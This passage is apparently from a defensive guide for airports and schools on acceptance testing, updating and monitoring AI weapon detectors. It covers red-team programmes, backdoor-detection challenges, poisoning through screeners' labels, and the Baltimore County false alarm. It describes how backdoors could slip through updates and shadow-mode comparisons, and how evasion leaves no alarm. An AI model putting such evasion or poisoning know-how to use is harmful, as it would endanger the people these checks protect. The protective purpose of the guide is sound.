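*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes NIST's Dioptra as a test environment in which users can easily swap the model, images, attack and defence. This makes it suitable for running the same test on two versions of a product. NIST released it in full on 26 July 2024, according to SC Media. OODA Loop quotes NIST as saying that the software is for customers as well as developers. A customer still needs the vendor's cooperation and someone who can connect the product to Dioptra.

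HEART is a selection of attacks from the larger Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, adapted for people who test AI for the US Department of Defense. Anyone can install it, and it has a simple interface for users who write little code. Its patch attacks on object detectors are white-box and work only on still images, while the larger toolbox also covers black-box attacks and video. A buyer's technical team could use HEART to check that an attack works on a public detector before paying a laboratory to try it on the vendor's product.

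Two other tools may suit particular jobs. The *Adversarial Test Toolbox*, listed by ITEA 4 with a contact at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, creates attacks on one model and tries them on another. This test suits cases where a vendor keeps its model's weights secret. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) presents a workbench that lets non-specialists design a single attack for a real situation, instead of measuring average results over a large data set.

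Buyers can also test vendors' tools for finding backdoors. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) provides 128 trained object detectors, half of which have a backdoor that makes them misclassify images with a trigger. A vendor who claims its scanner is reliable can run it on these models and report how many backdoors it found and how many clean models it flagged. The result would be more convincing if an independent laboratory ran the scanner on new models, since the vendor may have developed it on the public ones. Because the backdoors in the public models cause misclassification, testing on them would not show how well the scanner finds triggers that make objects vanish.

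The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid Cignal to create 250 synthetic images of carry-on bags, which became available in summer 2026. Bielby (2026) reports that they include X-ray and CT images. Scanner manufacturers and AI developers can request them, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. The stated aim is to reduce false alarms and improve accuracy, not to make software resistant to attack. Because vendors may train on these images, an airport shouldn't use them as its secret test set. Even if all 250 showed a weapon and the software found every one, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1.2%, and that bound would apply only to synthetic bags.

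### US government test programmes

The TSA tests the cybersecurity of its checkpoint equipment, but its terms can confuse a buyer. *Transportation Screening Equipment (TSE) Cybersecurity Briefing* (Colón, 2023) describes three kinds of test. An "adversarial assessment" checks whether the equipment can keep screening during a cyber attack. A second test uses automated tools to help find technical weaknesses, and a third checks the required security controls. None of these descriptions includes patterns or objects that fool the detector, so a vendor who reports a successful adversarial assessment may have shown only that the equipment withstands a cyber attack.

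The TSA scheme is still a useful model for the conventional part of an acceptance test. Some faults lead to automatic failure, such as the use of Telnet, an old and insecure method of remote access. A buyer can do the same, for example by failing a product whose installed files don't match the hashes in the offer. Colón also presented a rating concept that runs from 0 ("do not use") to 5 (low risk). Colón warns that test results are usually out of date within months or even weeks, which is one reason to test again after updates.

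Other DHS work deals more directly with detectors. ExecutiveGov reports that the department's Transportation Security Laboratory is studying machine learning for finding concealed threats and wants vendors to test some AI technologies for certification. According to AFCEA, DHS researchers are also mapping how attackers could target AI in border technology such as licence plate readers. An American airport can ask the TSA whether either project covers the product it wants to buy.

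SABER is the most ambitious public programme for attacking AI systems in realistic conditions. DARPA announced it in January 2025 because nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks in military operations, so the risks were largely unknown, according to DARPA's *SABER* page. The programme will last 24 months and build a team of attackers who combine physical objects, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. They will target self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

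SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages of DARPA's SABER programme. The team plans for four months, runs exercises against ground vehicles for nine months, repeats them with drones, and then writes up its methods. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. Although the headline refers to defending AI, DARPA states that SABER assesses weaknesses and does not develop defences.

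Civilian buyers can't count on getting SABER's tools or results. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and contractors may publish only after DARPA's review. The original notice, *Future Program* (2025), describes the toolkit as equipment for attack teams in the Department of Defense and the wider US government. A federal agency that runs checkpoints might one day get access, but a school district or a European airport probably won't.

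Buyers can copy parts of DARPA's public test design. Each exercise lasts at least seven days, so the attackers have time to learn from failed attempts. They work with different amounts of information about the target, which shows how much the system's security depends on secrecy. DARPA considers the computing resources they use when it measures their effectiveness, and it plans to test poisoned data pipelines as well as attacks on the finished system. An airport could write the first three features into a laboratory contract. The data poisoning test needs the vendor's help, because someone would have to plant harmless marked images in a copy of the training data and see whether the vendor's checks find them.

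## Updates, monitoring and alarm review after installation

An acceptance test covers one version of a product, in one configuration, on specific equipment. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold. In its survey of baggage software, CASRA expected regulators to certify each product separately for every type of scanner and recertify it after a change. A school usually has to decide for itself when to retest.

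### Changes that call for new tests

Some changes to how a product behaves are easy to overlook. Dimensionless Technologies told CASRA that it adjusts alarm thresholds when it retrains its model. Installing SeeTrue's product included scanning a test piece and making a short adjustment. Reinstalling such a product could therefore change how it behaves, even if the version number stays the same.

New procedures can also create security gaps, even when the equipment is unchanged. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes undercover tests in which US government investigators tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The investigators asked whether the technology could detect threats in footwear well enough to support a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on.

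| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model weights or image processing | Ordinary and attack tests on recorded images, then some inert weapons on site |
| New alarm threshold or rule for combining frames | Misses and false alarms together, at the new setting |
| Camera replaced or moved, or new lighting | Distance and lighting tests for that camera |
| Scanner repaired or recalibrated | Image quality, then some inert weapons |
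| Different scanner model | The whole acceptance test |
| New reviewers, phone numbers or police procedure | A drill from alarm to response, including a cancelled alarm |

### An update procedure

A site can handle a routine update in five steps:

1. The vendor sends the version number, a list of changed files and its new test results within the agreed notice period.
2. Staff check the signature and compare the hash of each file with the notice. They stop if a hash differs or if a file has changed that the notice doesn't mention.
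3. Staff run the old and new versions on a private regression set, a fixed collection of test images that shows whether an update has made anything worse.
4. The site runs the new version on one lane or a few cameras for a week or two before installing it everywhere.
5. Staff keep the old files and settings, and practise returning to them before they need to.

The regression set can reuse recordings from the acceptance test, including the scenes with attack objects. Like the acceptance test samples, it should stay secret from the vendor. Almost all the vendors in CASRA's survey had built an emulator, a program that runs the detector on recorded images without a scanner. Staff should run the emulator on a computer with no network connection and erase the computer afterwards, since the software might store the images or send them to the vendor. Replaying recordings does not test the scanner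 itself, so staff should still send a few inert weapons through the lane.

Suppose the old version misses 10 of 200 knives and the new version misses 16. The new version finds 6 of the 10 knives the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, at least 12 of the 18 changed results would be new misses about 12% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the update is worse. Staff should look at the 12 images before deciding. If nine of them show the same kind of knife, the site has a good reason to refuse the update, and it can describe the knife to the vendor without handing over the images.

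During the staged release, the site can run the new version in shadow mode, where it analyses images but its alarms have no effect. Pangiam's trials worked this way at the time of the survey. Staff then view every image on which only one of the two versions raised an alarm. If the versions disagreed on 2% of bags at the invented airport with 10,000 bags a day, staff would view 200 images a day, which would take about 33 minutes at ten seconds each.

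The comparison might expose a backdoor that arrived with the update, because the old version would still raise an alarm on the bag. But an attacker could wait to use the backdoor until the site had switched the old version off. Returning to the old version doesn't always remove the backdoor, because both versions may contain it if it came from the vendor's starting weights.

### Images sent back from customer sites

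Images from real sites can improve a detector because they show the local trays, the season's clothes and new products that keep causing false alarms. Auxilia told CASRA that it collected images with its clients' agreement, and Neural Guard saved images and used them when a customer commented on performance. IDSS periodically updated its software using field data, then sent the new version for certification.

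The danger comes mainly from the labels. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detection software with the recorded decisions of more than 100 airport inspectors on 33,819 X-ray images. An expert then judged which had been right. The inspectors had cleared 5,313 of the bags that the software flagged, and 840 of these (16%) contained a prohibited item. A vendor that treated every clearance as proof of a harmless bag would have trained its detector to ignore the prohibited items in those 840 bags. This would have happened without an attacker, and a dishonest screener's false labels would have been hard to find among so many honest mistakes.

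A screener's decision should therefore only select an image for review. Someone else should label the image without seeing that decision. A record that staff opened the bag and found nothing is much better evidence than a screener's click. Each image also needs an entry in the provenance record, including its site and date.

Vendors can limit how many images of each weapon class come from any one site, which matters most when many airports share a model. They can also hold new images for a few months before using them, in case an incident comes to light. Both measures slow learning about new threats, so a vendor may reasonably make exceptions for images its own staff recorded. Before release, the vendor should train the model with and without the new images and compare the two versions on data it has checked carefully. This comparison can reveal general damage to the model but probably won't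 reveal a backdoor.

Buyers have the most control over which images leave their site. They can turn off automatic uploads and approve each batch. This doesn't protect them from poisoned images sent by other customers, so they still have to ask the vendor how it checks other customers' uploads.

### What to monitor

The alarm rate is the easiest figure to track. Staff should record it for each lane or camera, because a site-wide average can hide a fault in one place. A lane with 2,500 bags a day and a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 125 false alarms a day, usually varying by chance between 104 and 146. Holidays and weather will widen this range. If one lane jumps to 180 while the others stay the same, its scanner is the first thing to check. If all lanes jump the morning after an update, the update is the more likely cause.

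If the product logs a confidence score for every image, including those without an alarm, staff can spot a change earlier by comparing this month's scores with those from the weeks after acceptance. A general shift may come from an ageing scanner, a dirty lens or a changed file. Only a few people should see the scores, because the scores would also help an attacker.

Repeated alarms on the same kind of harmless object deserve a closer look. They may mean that a new product has reached the shops, or that someone is testing what the software reacts to. Staff should save the original images, because a screenshot loses detail that an investigator may need.

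Monitoring and alarm review do not reliably reveal a successful evasion, because it triggers no alarm. The bag's score can also be well below the threshold, as the *BadDet* backdoors showed, so the bag may look like thousands of harmless ones.

Staff can measure misses directly by planting test items. Suppose they send 20 inert weapons through the lanes each week and investigate if the software misses six or more. With a true detection rate of 90%, chance would trigger an investigation in about one week in 90. If the rate fell to 50%, a week's test would trigger one 98% of the time. But ordinary test weapons reveal only a general decline. An attack that hides one prepared bag leaves the detection rate for all other bags unchanged, so some planted bags should contain attack objects that a laboratory made for the acceptance test.

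Many airports also use threat image projection, which inserts recorded images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. It measures how well screeners perform and gives them feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. An airport should ask whether the system inserts the weapon before or after the detector analyses the bag, because if it does so afterwards, the result does not measure the detector's performance.

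When a weapon is found after the software has cleared the bag, that miss is the most valuable evidence. The site can learn from the miss only if it still has the image, so it should keep cleared images for as long as the law and its storage allow.

### What human review adds

How much human review adds depends on which images people see. The table compares review arrangements by recalculating the results of the study by Huang and colleagues from the inspectors' recorded decisions. A prohibited item was present in 8,627 images.

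| Arrangement | Images people view | Bags to search | Prohibited items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 33,819 | 9,011 | 840 (9.7%) |
| Software alone | 0 | 13,240 | 339 (3.9%) |
| Inspectors view only images with an alarm | 13,240 | 7,927 | 1,179 (13.7%) |
| Staff search every bag with an alarm, and inspectors view the rest | 20,579 | 14,324 | None counted |

The paper gives only 339 misses for the third arrangement because it assumes that inspectors would confirm every correct alarm, but in their recorded decisions they had cleared 840 of those bags. The true figure might lie between the two, as the inspectors apparently decided without the software's boxes and might have looked more carefully with them. The perfect result in the last row isn't credible either, because the team's categories don't include items that both the inspectors and the software missed.

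Most of the items were power banks, so the software's average detection rate is a poor guide to how well it finds weapons. Inspectors rejected 144 images for rare items, including knives, tools and alcohol. None of the software's 13,240 alarms was for these items. An airport that adopted alarm-only viewing because the software found 96% of prohibited items could have missed knives that its inspectors would otherwise have found.

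*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on weapons. The team analysed the results of 99 professional screeners, who looked for bombs, guns and knives in realistic images. A simulated aid marked possible explosives, including 48 of the 64 bombs. The screeners found between 90% and 93% of all the bombs, depending on the test condition. Even if they confirmed every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the aid missed.

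That figure is probably too high for a working checkpoint. About a quarter of the test images contained a threat, and people find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare. The bombs also were not designed to fool the aid or the screener.

In some images in the same experiment, the aid marked a harmless area while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who saw these misplaced boxes had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher. The effect for guns was less clear. False boxes produced by attacks like X-Adv might distract screeners in the same way. Huegli and colleagues recommend a further search of every bag with an explosives alarm, while screeners continue to inspect the images for other threats.

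Frequent false alarms may also lead operators to start ignoring alarms. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) calls this a cry-wolf effect. A site should therefore measure how often reviewers dismiss real alarms.

Some vendors expect screeners to see fewer images in future. In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, Leanne Simpson of Smiths Detection writes that screeners increasingly step in only when the system is uncertain. This works well for borderline images but fails against an attack that makes the software classify a dangerous bag as harmless with high confidence.

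Reviewing alerts also cannot catch weapons that a camera system fails to flag. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, a maker of gun detection software. The student alleges that the software was running but did not identify the gun before the first shots. If that is true, reviewers had no alert to check before the shooting began.

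### The Baltimore County case

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software raised a false alarm about a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, although no one had attacked the software. School safety staff cancelled the alert, but armed police still came.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

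Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. According to The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received the notification, ten in the police department. The principal opened the notification from a text message and enlarged the video, which could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. The table separates their claims, which no court has yet decided, from the official accounts. The claims come from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) and its case page *Omnilert*, from Matthews, and from Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026).

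| Point | Official accounts | Students' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the alert | The position and angle of a student's hand, together with the object and its reflections | The software took a bag of chips for a gun and gave a 90% probability |
| Vendor's review | Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the software's initial detections in the district | Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert |
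| Call to the police | The principal didn't know about the cancellation | The principal sent a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active |
| Police response | Officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon | Eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and four students were handcuffed and searched |
| Accuracy | Fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required the police | More than 99% of alerts were false |

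The two accuracy figures measure different things. Matthews points out that some alerts that needed no police response involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, but the student's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

Both sides agree that reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes. However, the original alert stayed in circulation, and people outside the review could act on it. Someone who deliberately caused a false alarm could therefore bring armed police to a school even if the reviewers did their job perfectly.

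The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt these recommendations. Training helps, but a better design would give people less to remember. Only the reviewers should receive an unconfirmed alert, and it should go to a backup reviewer if nobody responds within, say, 30 seconds. A cancellation should replace the image on every device.

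The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also recommends that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Officers should know that the report came from software. If a caller has seen a gun in person, the dispatcher should treat the call as a new report, and these checks must not delay the response.

### A plan for suspected evasion or poisoning

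The site should write its plan in advance and name a person on each shift who can start it without the vendor's approval. Good reasons to start it include a weapon found in a cleared bag, a file with the wrong hash, or a vendor warning about stolen weights or altered data.

1. Staff deal with the weapon or person first, under the site's ordinary security rules.
2. They save the original image, scores, logs, model and settings files before anyone restarts or updates the system. The police or another authorised person keeps any suspicious object.
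3. An airport goes back to having screeners view every image on all lanes with the affected version. A school has a trained person confirm each alert on live video, and posts extra staff because the software may be missing guns.
4. The named contact tells the vendor through the secure channel, and informs the police and the aviation authority where relevant. Nobody describes the suspected method in ordinary email.
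5. A laboratory runs the saved image on the installed version, the accepted version and an unrelated detector. It also rescans the bag in several positions, with and without the suspicious object.
6. The vendor searches for similar images from other sites and traces any suspect training data through its provenance records.
7. The site returns to normal operation only after the fixed version passes the update tests. Staff add the new case to the private regression set.

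The laboratory's results in step 5 can help narrow down the cause. If only the new version misses the weapon, the update is suspect. If all three detectors miss it, ordinary concealment or an attack that transfers between models is more likely. An object that hides the weapon in almost every position suggests a backdoor, since the optimised objects in the X-Adv tests lost much of their effect when moved. These signs aren't conclusive, but the site should resume human inspection of the images without waiting for proof.
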